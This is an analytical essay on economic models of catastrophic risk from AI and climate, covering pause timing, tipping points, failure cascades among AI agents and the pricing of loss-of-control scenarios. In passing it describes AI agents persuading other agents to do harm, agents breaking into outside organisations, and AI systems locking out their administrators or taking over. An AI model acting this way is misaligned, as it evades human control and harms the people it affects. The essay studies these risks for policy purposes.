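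The argument also applies only if all technology accelerates together. Speeding up AI while vaccines, cybersecurity and regulation continue at their old pace could raise the total risk. The planner's behaviour is not a forecast, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that bad enough policy could reverse their conclusion. *Existential risk and growth deep dive 2*, a critique of an earlier version of the paper, notes that some of that version's conclusions depend on the values chosen for parameters such as these exponents.

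For step risk, suppose the yearly hazard is proportional to the speed of technological change raised to a power ζ (zeta). Doubling the speed multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time taken to make the same advances, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 2^(ζ−1). With ζ = 0.5 the total falls by 29%, with ζ = 1 it stays the same, and with ζ = 2 it doubles. Jones's models correspond to ζ = 1. Under step risk, stopping altogether is the safest course, because the dangerous advances never happen.

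An optimal planner responds to faster change by spending more on safety. Once that spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers the total risk if ζ is below 1 + β/(η − 1), which is 5 with the numbers above. This high limit depends on safety measures that cover many experiments at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that testing wastewater for new diseases does this, but every laboratory has to buy its own protective equipment.

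In a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically positive and may easily be high. Faster growth raises consumption and lowers risk up to that rate, but beyond it, further gains in consumption come with more risk.

The argument is persuasive against permanent stagnation, but it is little help in deciding whether to slow AI for a year. In the example, wealth has to grow for 25 years before the hazard starts to fall. With the 30% growth in Growiec and Prettner's main case, possible consumption would rise as much in about two years, but governments would then have to increase safety spending just as fast.

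### A hazard that falls with safety research

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a much shorter period. In Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, capability F runs from 0, when AI can automate machine-learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The monthly hazard is

Hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the state risk of having a system of capability F, and k(F) × speed is the step risk of moving to a stronger one. The stock of safety knowledge, S, lowers both in the same proportion, so the same capability can carry different risks at different dates.

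At full speed, the hazard per unit of capability rises exponentially to nine times its starting level. Development also accelerates, so three-quarters of the risk falls in the last 3 of the 18 months.

Gan fits the equation to two figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the example, the chance of catastrophe is 75% over 18 months at full speed, and 40% under a regime in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues and computing power does not grow, would also lower the chance to 40%. Both percentages are illustrative judgments, not estimates from data.

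Gan (2026) shows in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* how the two figures determine the productivity of safety research. A 75% chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, and a 40% chance to 0.511. If each month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard, twelve months leave 35.6% of the 1.386, or 0.493. Living with the first system for the extra year adds 0.018, which brings the total to 0.511.

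The 75% risk at full speed matters at least as much as the pause. If that risk were 25% and research were equally productive, the same pause would leave a risk of about 10%. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%.

### When computing power keeps growing

Companies would probably keep installing chips during a pause. In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, which doubles research speed every year. A laboratory that pauses for a year and then returns to its usual division of compute finishes about 11 months after the pause ends, instead of the 18 months it would have taken without a pause. Safety researchers therefore have about seven fewer months after the pause to work before the most dangerous systems arrive.

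| Policy | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Full speed | 75% |
| 12-month pause, compute frozen, usual safety research | 40% |
| Same pause, compute growing, usual research share afterwards | 52% |
| As above, with freed compute going to safety research during the pause | 20% |
| As above, with development afterwards held to its original pace | 15% |

The 52% comes from solving Gan's equations for that case, and the other figures are Gan's. Growing compute cancels about a third of the benefit of the original pause. It can also make a pause more useful, because a laboratory that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its compute, instead of half, to repeat the original path, and could use the rest for safety.

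Timing also matters. Gan measures what a month of pause is worth as

Learning per month × hazard still ahead − hazard of waiting

At the start this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. It turns negative after about 16 months, because by then most of the danger is past and the current system is already very dangerous. At the end, the state hazard alone is 0.6 a month, so waiting one month carries a 45% chance of catastrophe.

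Growing compute also weakens an agreement between countries to pause AI development. *Agreements Have a Clock* models a rival that starts six months behind the leader and makes 81% of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. If only the leader halts, the rival needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less to absorb as the gap closes. If both countries pause and the rival secretly resumes, it could still catch up in 12 months if it resumed immediately, but it would need only 8.6 months if it resumed after a year and 5.7 months if it resumed after two, even though neither country's capability changed during the pause.

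The leader then has less time to discover the cheating and respond. Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for cooperating, 3.2 for cheating undetected and 1 for an open race. With these payoffs, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of detection is at least 32%. Reaching 32% in less time requires more monitoring, and after 18.9 months the monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. If they also commit to equal safety research, this happens after 25.5 months. These dates depend on invented payoffs, but the shrinking warning time follows from compute growth alone, so it is harder to dismiss.

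The risk also depends on what happens after one country finishes developing its AI. With a two-year pause by both countries, the risk is 7% if the first to finish can end the danger everywhere, for example by defending against the other country's AI. The risk is 79% if the other country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too. Knowing the hazard at each capability level more precisely would not tell us which of these assumptions is right.

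### Deaths during the delay

If AI would cure diseases or slow ageing, waiting for a safer AI also means that more people die before they can benefit. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". He takes a person-affecting view, counting only the interests of people alive now. His models include progress in safety, discounting and differences in the quality of life, and he concludes that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

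In his simplest case, successful AI raises life expectancy to 1,400 years. Someone with 40 years left would gain on average if the chance of death were below about 97%. Like Jones's model, this calculation treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as certain death for 97% of people, and few people would agree to either.

His other models let the risk fall with time. The trade-off is easiest to see if people care only about living long enough to benefit from AI. Suppose 1% of them die each year, and safety research cuts the remaining AI risk, P, at a rate s. The best moment to launch is when

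s × P / (1 − P) = 1%

The left side is the proportional increase in the chance of surviving the launch if we wait another year. The next table uses invented values for the starting risk and the pace of research.

| Risk if launched today | Best delay if research removes 2% of the remaining risk a year | Best delay if it removes 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 7 years |
| 80% | 44 years | 13 years |

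Slow progress on safety can justify either no delay or a very long one, depending on the starting risk. If the risk starts at 20%, waiting reduces it too little to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime. If it starts at 80%, even a small reduction each year outweighs the deaths of 1% of the population.

For many settings, Bostrom favours moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth" in an abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). But in Gan's basic scenario, the best time to pause is at the start. The two results could agree if stronger systems make safety research more productive. When Gan triples the productivity of safety research over the 18 months and assumes that half of early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to start the pause moves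 to month 9, although the gain over pausing immediately is only about three percentage points. A late pause also requires the finished system to be fairly safe before its release, and the break-ins of 2026 are evidence against that.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, objects to the case for speed, and in *Full speed ahead* he calls this kind of accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Much of the disagreement is about whose interests count. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he set aside the impersonal view, which aims to minimise existential risk, and warns readers not to fixate on the numbers. If future generations count, losing all of them would be far worse than a 1% yearly death rate, and the best delay could be much longer.

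### A fixed equation for a changing risk

The simplest form of the stationarity objection doesn't apply to these models, because the hazard at a given capability can change. But each model uses a fixed equation for that change. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, α and β keep the same values for centuries. In Gan's basic scenario, a month of ordinary safety research always removes the same share of later hazard, whether the systems are weak or far beyond human ability.

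That share comes from the judgment about the pause. If the AI Futures Project had put the risk at 60% instead of 40%, the fitted share would be 3.6% a month instead of 8.3%. At 20%, it would be 14.5%. DICE is also based on a single point, but economists can compare the lower end of its curve with observed warming. Nobody has observed how a month of safety research changes the chance of an AI catastrophe.

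Gan models a rival country, but in Gan's hazard equation an existing system never becomes more dangerous just because time passes. If wider access raised the hazard by 9% a month, it would cancel everything ordinary safety research achieved, and a pause would only prolong exposure to the hazard.

Making an assumption about the rate of learning still helps, because people can argue about that rate more usefully than about a single probability of doom. Researchers can test whether a method that controls today's models also works on stronger ones, which bears on whether safety knowledge keeps its value. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that current models make safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. Gan thinks this is a reason for optimism but doesn't give regulators a number they could use. Even good experiments would not directly measure the rate of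 learning, because fewer failures in a test may not mean a proportional fall in the chance of catastrophe.

The models are therefore most useful for finding what a policy's effect depends on. They show that a pause without safety research adds state risk, and that the same pause can become less effective as compute grows. But they are not evidence that a year's pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, because Gan assumed both figures.

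## Can the models represent sudden jumps and cascades?

In Gan's model, as in DICE, a small increase in the driver causes a small increase in harm. Many of the outcomes people fear would instead occur when a system passes a threshold or when one failure sets off others. A steeper damage curve may not be enough to represent these outcomes, because in some models the economy returns to growth after any loss the model can compute.

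### An economy that always recovers

Keen and colleagues make this objection to DICE. They raised the damage coefficient in the 2017 version from 0.00236 to 0.18236, about 77 times as high. Warming of 2.3°C then destroys 98% of output, and consumption falls below $400 per person a year, which may be too little to live on. The economy stagnates for a long time and then grows again. With the coefficient at 0.16236, the economy catches up with the original run by 2500. At 0.19236, the program finds no solution and returns an error rather than predicting a collapse.

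DICE behaves this way because it has a single equilibrium, a long-run path to which the economy returns after any shock. Population and productivity keep growing whatever happens to output, and capital has such a small exponent that destroying 90% of the capital stock only halves output. Output per unit of capital is then five times as high as before, so the same saving rate rebuilds the stock quickly. In the 98% run, the capital stock falls to 0.05 years' worth of output. The US ratio was 3.36 in 2019 and has never been below 1.

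The solution method also excludes collapse. From any starting point, only one level of consumption leads to the long-run path, and the method discards all others in advance.

The test is limited because Keen and colleagues always let the planner choose the best policy. With such high damage, the planner stops all industrial emissions immediately, at a carbon price above $500 a tonne. If emissions continued and warming passed 2.34°C, the same equation would give a loss of all output. DICE's optimal policy is therefore drastic when its damage estimates are high, and for climate policy those estimates matter more than the model's inability to represent collapse. That inability makes the model unsuitable for questions about human extinction, because it assumes a recovery that is itself in doubt.

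### Adding a jump to a climate model

The simplest approach replaces a possible jump with a certain loss. Around 2000, Nordhaus considered a shutdown of the Atlantic circulation, which carries heat northwards. According to Keen and colleagues, he assumed it would cost up to 30% of world GDP and have a 0.6% chance of happening at 3°C of warming. The expected loss is less than 0.2% of GDP, but he assumed strong risk aversion and estimated that people would pay 1% of GDP to avoid the danger, which was about half of his total damage at 3°C. Including this amount raises the carbon price, but the damage curve stays smooth and the shutdown never occurs in the model.

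PAGE instead puts the jump into the damage calculation, as an extra loss that becomes possible above 3°C. To see how this affects the carbon price, suppose each degree above 3°C adds 20 percentage points to the chance of losing 15% of output. The expected loss then rises by an extra 3 percentage points per degree. At 4°C, the DICE curve rises by 2.8 points per degree, so adding this term would roughly double the harm from another tonne of emissions at that temperature. It would add nothing if warming stayed below 3°C. Where the threshold is set therefore matters as much as the size of the loss, and Keen and colleagues complain that economists have put such jumps at arbitrary temperatures, well above the 2°C at which tipping points become likely.

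Derek Lemoine and Christian Traeger assume that nobody knows where the threshold is. Their planner believes it is equally likely to be at any temperature between today's and an upper limit. Reaching a new temperature without tipping rules out all the lower ones and makes the remaining ones more likely. The table uses invented numbers, with a range of 1.5 to 6.5°C and a permanent loss of 5% of output after tipping.

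| Warming reached without tipping | Chance that the next 0.1°C causes tipping | Expected loss from tipping, per further degree |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 2% | 1.0 percentage points |
| 3°C | 2.9% | 1.4 percentage points |
| 4°C | 4% | 2.0 percentage points |
| 5.5°C | 10% | 5.0 percentage points |

At 1.5°C, the DICE curve also has a slope of 1.0, so the threat of tipping doubles the harm from another tonne of emissions. This is a step risk because the danger ends if warming stops.

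In Lemoine and Traeger's model, tipping changes how the climate behaves from then on, and the cost comes from living with and responding to the altered system. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, found that possible tipping points raise the best near-term carbon tax by up to 45% and lower peak warming by up to 0.5°C. Lemoine and Traeger (2014), in *Watch Your Step*, report that the effect on the tax grows over time.

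Yongyang Cai, Kenneth Judd and Thomas Lontzek's DSICE, a version of DICE with random shocks, makes tipping gradual and irreversible. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* describes the loss from tipping as a Markov chain, a process that moves at random between a fixed list of states, in this case 16 levels of damage. The loss is zero before tipping, then passes through four temporary stages to a permanent final one. The planner does not know when tipping will start, how long it will take or how large the final loss will be.

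The chance of tipping in DSICE depends on the temperature, so the danger continues after warming stops, which makes it a state risk.

*The Social Cost of Carbon with Economic and Climate Risks* (2015) finds that the threat of a climate tipping event raises the carbon price immediately, even under moderate assumptions. In one application, the threat of a single event, with cautious assumptions about its speed and size, raises today's optimal carbon tax by about 50%. The threat of a faster, more severe but still plausible event raises it by more than 200%.

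Discounting is part of the reason. *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change* (2020) notes that the effective discount rate is much lower for random tipping losses than for ordinary damage. Preventing tipping works like insurance, because it pays off in futures where people are poorer than they expected and an extra dollar is worth more.

Cai, Lontzek and the climate scientist Timothy Lenton then put five tipping systems into DSICE and let them affect one another. Meltwater from Greenland, for example, makes a collapse of the Atlantic circulation more likely. The more than eightfold rise in the social cost of carbon that Keen and colleagues cite comes from this work. Nordhaus found in 2019 that the loss of the Greenland ice sheet adds little to the cost of climate change. According to *The Role of Uncertainty in Controlling Climate Change*, his result agrees with the DSICE result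 when the interactions are switched off. A modeller who studied the five systems one at a time could therefore find each fairly unimportant and miss the cascade.

These models can represent sudden and permanent losses, but their growth economy is much the same as in DICE. Tipping reduces output by some share but does not remove the economy's tendency to recover.

### Does crossing a threshold produce a fat tail?

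*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025), a short paper that was under peer review, applies catastrophe theory to AI. Catastrophe theory is the mathematics of systems that change abruptly when a setting changes slightly. Here the setting is a random driver, α, such as computing power, autonomy or the strength of attacks on a system's safeguards. The loss, Y, is zero until α passes a threshold, α_c. Perrier argues that the chance of a very large loss is then almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, and that the losses have a fat tail.

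Whether this is true depends on what happens just past the threshold. Perrier's equations allow two possibilities:

Growing loss: Y = (α − α_c)^(mp)

Diverging loss: Y = (α − α_c)^(−mp)

The exponent m describes how the system's state changes with the driver, and p how the loss changes with the state. If the loss grows from zero, a loss above y requires the driver to be far past the threshold:

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α > α_c + y^(1/(mp)))

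Large losses then need extreme values of the driver, so the loss has a fat tail only if the driver does. If the loss diverges, it is infinite at the threshold and shrinks beyond it. A loss above y now requires the driver to be just past the threshold, in a band of width y^(−1/(mp)). For large y,

Pr(Y > y) ≈ f × y^(−1/(mp))

where f is the driver's probability density at the threshold. Almost any driver that can reach the threshold gives a fat tail in this case, and the average loss is infinite if mp is 1 or more.

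The table sets mp to 1. The driver follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is two standard deviations above the mean, so the chance of crossing it is 2.3%.

| Loss y | Chance of a greater loss if it grows | Chance of a greater loss if it diverges | Perrier's formula, diverging case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13% | 2.1% | 0.13% |
| 10 | Effectively 0 | 0.49% | 1.8% |
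| 100 | Effectively 0 | 0.053% | 2.2% |
| 1,000 | Effectively 0 | 0.0054% | 2.3% |

The last column comes from the paper's theorem, which states that

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ α_c + η(y))

where η(y) is a margin (not risk aversion) that falls to zero as y increases. Only a diverging loss has such a margin. But the formula then counts the wrong side of it, because the largest losses occur between α_c and α_c + η(y), not above. As written, it makes a loss above 1,000 more likely than a loss above 10, which is impossible. In the limit, every crossing of the threshold would cause an infinite loss.

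The worked example does not fit the theorem either. It uses m = ½, which makes the loss grow, and its margin increases with y when the theorem requires it to shrink. It is also meant to show a "fold", in which a safe state disappears and the system jumps elsewhere. The system settles at a low point of

V = x³ − αx

When α is negative, this curve has no low point, so there is no safe state to lose. When α is positive, the low point starts at x = 0 and moves away gradually, without jumping.

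Correcting the formula would fix the mathematics of the diverging case, but the case would still be hard to believe, because it implies that an AI system barely past the threshold would do almost unlimited harm while one far past it would do almost none.

A standard equation that does produce a jump is

V = x⁴/4 − x²/2 − αx

At α = 0 it has two low points, a safe one at x = −1 and a harmful one at x = 1. If the system starts in the safe state and α rises, x increases slightly. When α reaches 0.385, the safe low point vanishes at x = −0.58 and the system moves to x = 1.15. It then stays in the harmful state until α falls below −0.385. Keen and colleagues find that DICE lacks this kind of structure, in which there is more than one equilibrium and recovery is not automatic.

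The jump has a definite size, so the loss is either close to zero or at least a certain amount. If the driver follows a bell curve, the loss has no fat tail. A model can therefore have a sudden catastrophe without the fat tail that Weitzman worried about, or the reverse.

Perrier recommends finding the critical driver and keeping it well below its threshold. This is good advice even without the theorem, but Perrier does not specify which quantity is the driver, and nobody has located a threshold.

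### Reliance on AI as a kind of debt

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, models a crisis that builds up as people stop practising skills they have handed over to AI. "Cognitive capital", K, is what people can work out and check without AI. "Cognitive debt", B, is the stock of work they have produced with AI and could not reproduce or correct themselves. The driver is the ratio of debt to capital, B/K. The expected loss is

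Expected loss = P × κ × average of max(0, z × B − V)

P is the chance of a crisis, such as an outage or an error that many systems make at once. It rises with B/K and with how far a few AI systems dominate the market. The severity of the crisis is z, and V is society's capacity to catch errors, which rises with K. A loss occurs only if the debt exposed in a crisis exceeds V, and the constant κ converts the excess into a loss.

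The paper's abstract describes expected losses as convex in B/K, meaning that each further increase in reliance does more harm than the last. The formal result applies only near the point where losses begin. A proof in the appendix extends it to all levels, but contains a sign error in the second derivative of P. Because P is a probability, it cannot exceed 1 and must eventually level off.

As a simple case, let K, V, z and κ all equal 1 and P equal 1 − e^(−B/K). Raising the ratio from 0 to 1 adds nothing to the expected loss. Raising it from 1 to 2 adds 0.86, and each of the next few steps adds slightly more than 1. The curve therefore bends sharply where losses begin and is nearly straight afterwards. A regulator would need to know where the bend is, and data from years without losses would not show it.

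Quiet periods increase the danger in this model. People lower their estimate of the danger whenever nothing goes wrong. If they start at 30% and cut the estimate by a tenth each year, it falls to about 10% after ten quiet years. Because they feel safer, they rely more on AI, which raises the true danger. Meng calls this a "cognitive Minsky moment", after Hyman Minsky, the economist who argued that calm periods encourage risky borrowing. After a crisis, people with output targets to meet may even use more AI to repair the damage.

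In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the technology is either dangerous or not, so years without a disaster are evidence of safety. In Meng's model, the danger grows with use, which makes the same years misleading. Both models predict a calm record at first, and a regulator could not tell from the record alone which one applies. However, the false confidence in Meng's model depends on people learning naively. Meng accepts that people who understood how the risk builds up would not necessarily become less worried.

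The evidence covers only the short-run effects of using AI, not any lasting loss of skill. Meng cites an experiment in which professionals finished writing tasks 37% faster with a language model, and another in which consultants using AI did worse than those without it on problems outside its abilities. The paper's figures come from simulations with assumed parameters, and Meng leaves open in the conclusion whether the effect is large.

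### When one failure causes others

If failures can spread, a cascade can occur even without a threshold in the driver. In a preliminary paper, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) study groups of AI agents that share models, tools and passwords. In one of their models, failures are self-exciting, meaning that each failure temporarily raises the rate of others.

What matters is the branching ratio, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If the ratio is 0.5, one initial failure causes 0.5 others on average, those cause 0.25, and so on. The total is

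1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 2

In general the average total is 1 / (1 − ratio), as long as the ratio is below 1.

| Branching ratio | Average total, including the initial failure |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 1 or more | No finite average |

The last column works like a damage function of the branching ratio. Raising the ratio from 0 to 0.05 adds about one failure for every 20 initial failures, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 adds ten for each initial failure. A small increase in how freely agents communicate could therefore add few failures or many, depending on the starting ratio.

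A real group of agents is finite, so a cascade stops when it runs out of agents to reach. Nagaraj and Lee handle this with a second model, in which a compromised agent infects each agent it is linked to with some fixed probability. Large outbreaks are impossible in a big group with a ratio below 1. Above 1, an outbreak may still die out early, but if it takes hold it reaches a share S of the agents, where

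S = 1 − e^(−ratio × S)

They also distinguish two ways for a failure to spread. Agents can pass on a technical fault, such as a stolen password, or one agent can persuade another to do something harmful. In their example, technical faults alone give a ratio of 0.8, which is safe. Persuasion adds 0.4, for a total of 1.2. An outbreak that takes hold reaches 31% of the agents at that total and 64% at a total of 1.6. A company that tested only the technical links would miss the danger. Adding the ratios assumes that an agent compromised by either route can spread the failure by both. Otherwise, whether a large outbreak is possible depends on the larger ratio.

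Splitting the agents into isolated groups reduces the ratio. If links are spread evenly, splitting a group with a ratio of 1.5 in half lowers the ratio to 0.75, and the average total becomes 4. This protects against accidents that start in one place, but not against an attacker who can start cascades in both halves at once.

Isolation gives less protection if all the agents run the same model, because a faulty update reaches every group at once. Suppose such an update has a 3% chance of occurring and adds 1 unit to each agent's ordinary loss of 0.15. The average loss per agent is 0.18, but in the worst 5% of cases it averages 0.75, however many agents there are. If the agents failed independently, a large group's loss would almost always be close to 0.18 per agent. Using different models helps, but Nagaraj and Lee show that losses can still rise together if agents imitate one another more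 under stress.

### Which numbers has anyone measured?

None of the three AI papers measures its parameters. The climate models have more support for theirs, because experts have at least estimated the probabilities of tipping.

| Model | What people can observe now | What the modellers assume |
|---|---|---|
| Climate tipping models | Temperature and some early changes in ice and oceans | The chance of tipping (from expert judgment) and the final loss |
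| Perrier | Nothing, until someone identifies the driver | The driver's distribution, the threshold and both exponents |
| Meng | Market shares of AI systems | Cognitive debt and capital, and their effect on the chance and cost of a crisis |
| Nagaraj and Lee | Which agents share a model, and what each one can access | How often failures spread and how often shared faults occur |

The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it is to infer the missing numbers from an incident. If the 58% of agents that joined the attack had recruited one another as in the outbreak model, the branching ratio would have been about 1.5. But all the agents were in the same test, and many could have joined for the same reason without being recruited. Nagaraj and Lee point out that contagion, a shared cause and imitation can all produce the same totals. They suggest using experiments to tell them apart, for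 example by varying which agents may communicate.

Even a controlled experiment would need many failures to show whether cascades die out on their own. Suppose researchers observe 100 failures and trace 90 further failures directly to them, an estimated 0.9 further failures for each one observed. If the number of further failures follows a Poisson distribution, the 95% confidence interval for this ratio runs from about 0.71 to 1.09. At the low end, each initial failure leads to an average of 3.5 failures in total, including itself. At the high end, a cascade can spread until it runs out of agents or somebody stops it.

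## Can losses be estimated scenario by scenario?

A modeller who does not know how AI losses rise with capability can instead describe specific disasters and estimate the probability and loss of each. The expected total loss is the sum of each probability multiplied by its loss. Insurers already use this method for hurricanes and earthquakes. It could also supply the damage figure that Acemoglu and Lensman's model requires but does not estimate. The modeller does not have to choose a driver or a functional form, but does have to identify the disasters.

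### Twelve scenarios with a price

In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research searched 130 works for scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. They found 40, of which 12 described the outcome in enough detail to estimate the monetary loss. For about half of the 12, they used a published estimate for a similar event, and for the rest they made their own rough calculation.

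| Scenario | Basis of the price | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | World wealth, or $50,000 a life | $543.5 trillion |
| Pandemic that kills 25–35% of people | $50,000 a life | $120 trillion |
| Decades of economic dislocation | The Great Depression | $16.7 trillion |
| Simultaneous release of biological weapons | Covid-19 | $14.4 trillion |
| AI security system paralyses US infrastructure | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | $13.3 trillion |
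| Clashes between the US and China | Estimates for a conflict over Taiwan | $5.5 trillion |
| Prolonged blackouts | Value of the missing electricity | $2.26 trillion |
| Email assistants make people anxious | Medical costs in the US | $6.3 billion a year |
| AI steals money by hacking | "Billions of dollars" in the story | $3 billion |

Stix and colleagues wanted these prices so they could sort scenarios into broad classes, from minor deviations to extinction, and an error of a factor of two or three hardly matters for that. The lower boundary is $1.4 billion, based on a threshold US officials once used for events of national importance.

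It matters more to someone adding up expected losses. That person would also need probabilities, which Stix and colleagues deliberately do not give. If the blackouts had a 1% chance of happening each year, they would cost $23 billion a year on average. Extinction would cost more than twice as much with a chance of only 0.01%. The 28 stories that were too vague to price would count as zero in such a total, just as unlisted sectors do in the climate studies. Futures in which people survive but no longer control what happens to them would also count as zero, because the Playbook leaves them out as too uncertain.

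### Stand-ins for a depression and for extinction

World output fell by about 15% between 1929 and 1932. Stix and colleagues apply that percentage to today's world output of $111.3 trillion and get $16.7 trillion. This is one year's loss at the bottom of a depression, whereas the story describes decades of dislocation. They say the figure is probably far too low. If output stayed $16.7 trillion a year below normal, the undiscounted loss would reach $334 trillion after 20 years, and after 33 years it would exceed the dollar loss they assign to extinction.

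That comparison is more informative for the price of extinction, which equals less than five years of world output. This price is the average of two figures. The first is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, on the grounds that all of it would be lost. But this wealth consists of property and financial assets, so a person who owns nothing adds nothing to the total. The second is $600 trillion, from a 2004 book by the American judge Richard Posner, at $50,000 a life. A total of $600 trillion would require 12 billion lives at that rate. The Playbook assumes 8 billion people in its pandemic scenario, which would give $400 trillion.

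The value assigned to a life makes a much larger difference. Weitzman put the value of a statistical life at around 100 times yearly consumption. A hundred years of average world output per person is about $1.4 million, or $11,000 trillion for everyone, 20 times the Playbook's figure.

Even for past disasters, the estimated loss depends on what one counts. The Playbook uses a worldwide figure of $14.4 trillion for Covid-19, while *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of about $20 trillion for the United States alone. That report sets out how insurers could cover AI agents. Its authors come from insurers, universities and AI companies, and the lead author works for a company that insures AI.

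The hurricane figure has a different weakness, which is that it depends heavily on the averaging method. Hurricane Maria did damage equal to 87% of Puerto Rico's yearly output, which scales to $25.4 trillion for the whole United States, while Hurricane Sandy scales to $1.28 trillion. The Playbook takes the arithmetic mean of the two, $13.3 trillion. The geometric mean, which is the usual average for numbers of such different size, is $5.7 trillion. Hurricanes also destroy buildings, which a security system that locks out its administrators would not do.

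### Varying the blackout estimate

The blackout figure is the easiest to test because the calculation is short. In the story, AI systems that manage the power grid cut off customers for longer and longer. Stix and colleagues assume that 5–15% of demand in the US and the EU goes unmet for three months. Together the two use about 6,570 terawatt-hours a year, so the shortfall is between 82 and 246 terawatt-hours. They then multiply by the value of lost load, an estimate of what customers lose for each megawatt-hour they do not receive:

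Low: 82 million MWh × $10,000 = $0.82 trillion

High: 246 million MWh × $15,000 = $3.69 trillion

The average is $2.26 trillion. The Playbook mistakenly gives the low figure as $0.82 billion. The next table starts from the middle of each range and changes one assumption at a time. The story gives no duration for the blackouts, so the alternative durations are invented.

| Assumption | Low case | High case |
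|---|---|---|
| 10% unmet for three months at $12,500 per MWh | $2.1 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| 5% or 15% of demand unmet | $1.0 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| $10,000 or $15,000 per MWh | $1.6 trillion | $2.5 trillion |
| One month or twelve months | $0.7 trillion | $8.2 trillion |
| All three changes together | $0.3 trillion | $14.8 trillion |

The highest result is 54 times the lowest, and most of that comes from the duration.

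This calculation still contains a damage function, a straight line in which losses rise in proportion to missing electricity. At $12,500 per megawatt-hour, losing a tenth of US electricity for a year would cost 17% of US output, which seems possible. Losing 60% would cost all of US output, and losing all the electricity would cost more than the country produces. The price also comes from outages of 8 to 16 hours. In a blackout of several weeks, hospitals could run out of fuel for their generators, which would raise the loss per megawatt-hour, or people could buy their own generators, which would lower it. Applying the price to outages lasting months is an extrapolation, like extending a climate damage curve from 1.5°C to 6°C.

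Unlike a damage curve, a scenario estimate lets anyone see the assumptions and argue with them separately. An electrical engineer can say whether a 15% power shortfall could last three months, but nobody has comparable expertise on whether losses from AI rise with the square of its capability.

### Events seen, imagined and not yet imagined

In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter and his co-authors propose an organised way of producing both the stories and the numbers. They divide possible catastrophes into those that people have observed, those that people have imagined but not observed, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Events can move only towards the observed group. For example, in a 2022 story among the Playbook's twelve, an AI hacks into outside computer systems. AI agents broke into outside organisations in 2026, though they did not steal billions of dollars as the AI in the story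 does.

An analyst who uses only the first group treats the worst event so far as the worst possible, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Even if the danger never changes, the worst event of the next 50 years has an even chance of exceeding the worst of the last 50. With five years of records and ten years to plan for, the chance is two in three. If AI is becoming more capable, the chance is higher.

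The remedy in *Dark Speculation* is a repeated cycle:

1. An agency, which could be public or private, writes a detailed story of a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, the people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how often such an event would happen and what it would cost.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really occurred.
4. The agency combines the two sets of estimates and publishes them with the story.
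5. The agency writes a new story and the cycle starts again.

Another round is worth doing as long as the expected improvement in the estimates, plus the value of any new ideas for prevention, exceeds the cost of writing the scenario and estimating its losses.

Writers and underwriters work separately so that a gripping story does not raise the underwriters' estimate of its probability. The paper examines what happens if the underwriters overreact anyway and a single frightening story leads a regulator to ban a technology. In the paper's favourable case, the underwriters' error in estimating how often a disaster happens shrinks as the disaster gets larger. The opposite seems more likely, because larger disasters are rarer and so there is less evidence about their frequency.

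### A bomb in Atlanta

This cycle is modelled on an exercise in the US terrorism insurance programme. For 2024, the programme asked insurers to suppose that a car bomb had spread radioactive caesium over central Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a particular Tuesday. It specified the street corner, the wind speed and the area of contamination. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, even though no such attack has ever happened.

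The exercise shows that companies can price an imagined event when they have enough detail. An insurer can look up which of its customers have buildings or employees in the contaminated area and add up what it would owe them. But according to *Dark Speculation*, the exercise mainly involves estimating losses. It is therefore a precedent for estimating only the easier of the two numbers.

Specifying a scenario's place and weather more exactly also makes the loss easier to estimate but makes that exact event less likely. Suppose the chance of a radioactive bomb somewhere in a US city is 1 in 1,000 a year, spread evenly over 500 possible sites. The chance for one street corner is then 1 in 500,000 a year. Underwriters who priced only that corner would capture a five-hundredth of the expected loss, so they have to use it to represent all the other sites, although losses there would differ.

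Scenarios can also overlap. If one team writes about hackers who use AI to shut down a power grid and another writes about blackouts caused by AI, adding their expected losses counts some events twice. The paper notes that events must be distinct before their probabilities can be added, but it leaves the task of separating them to whoever runs the process.

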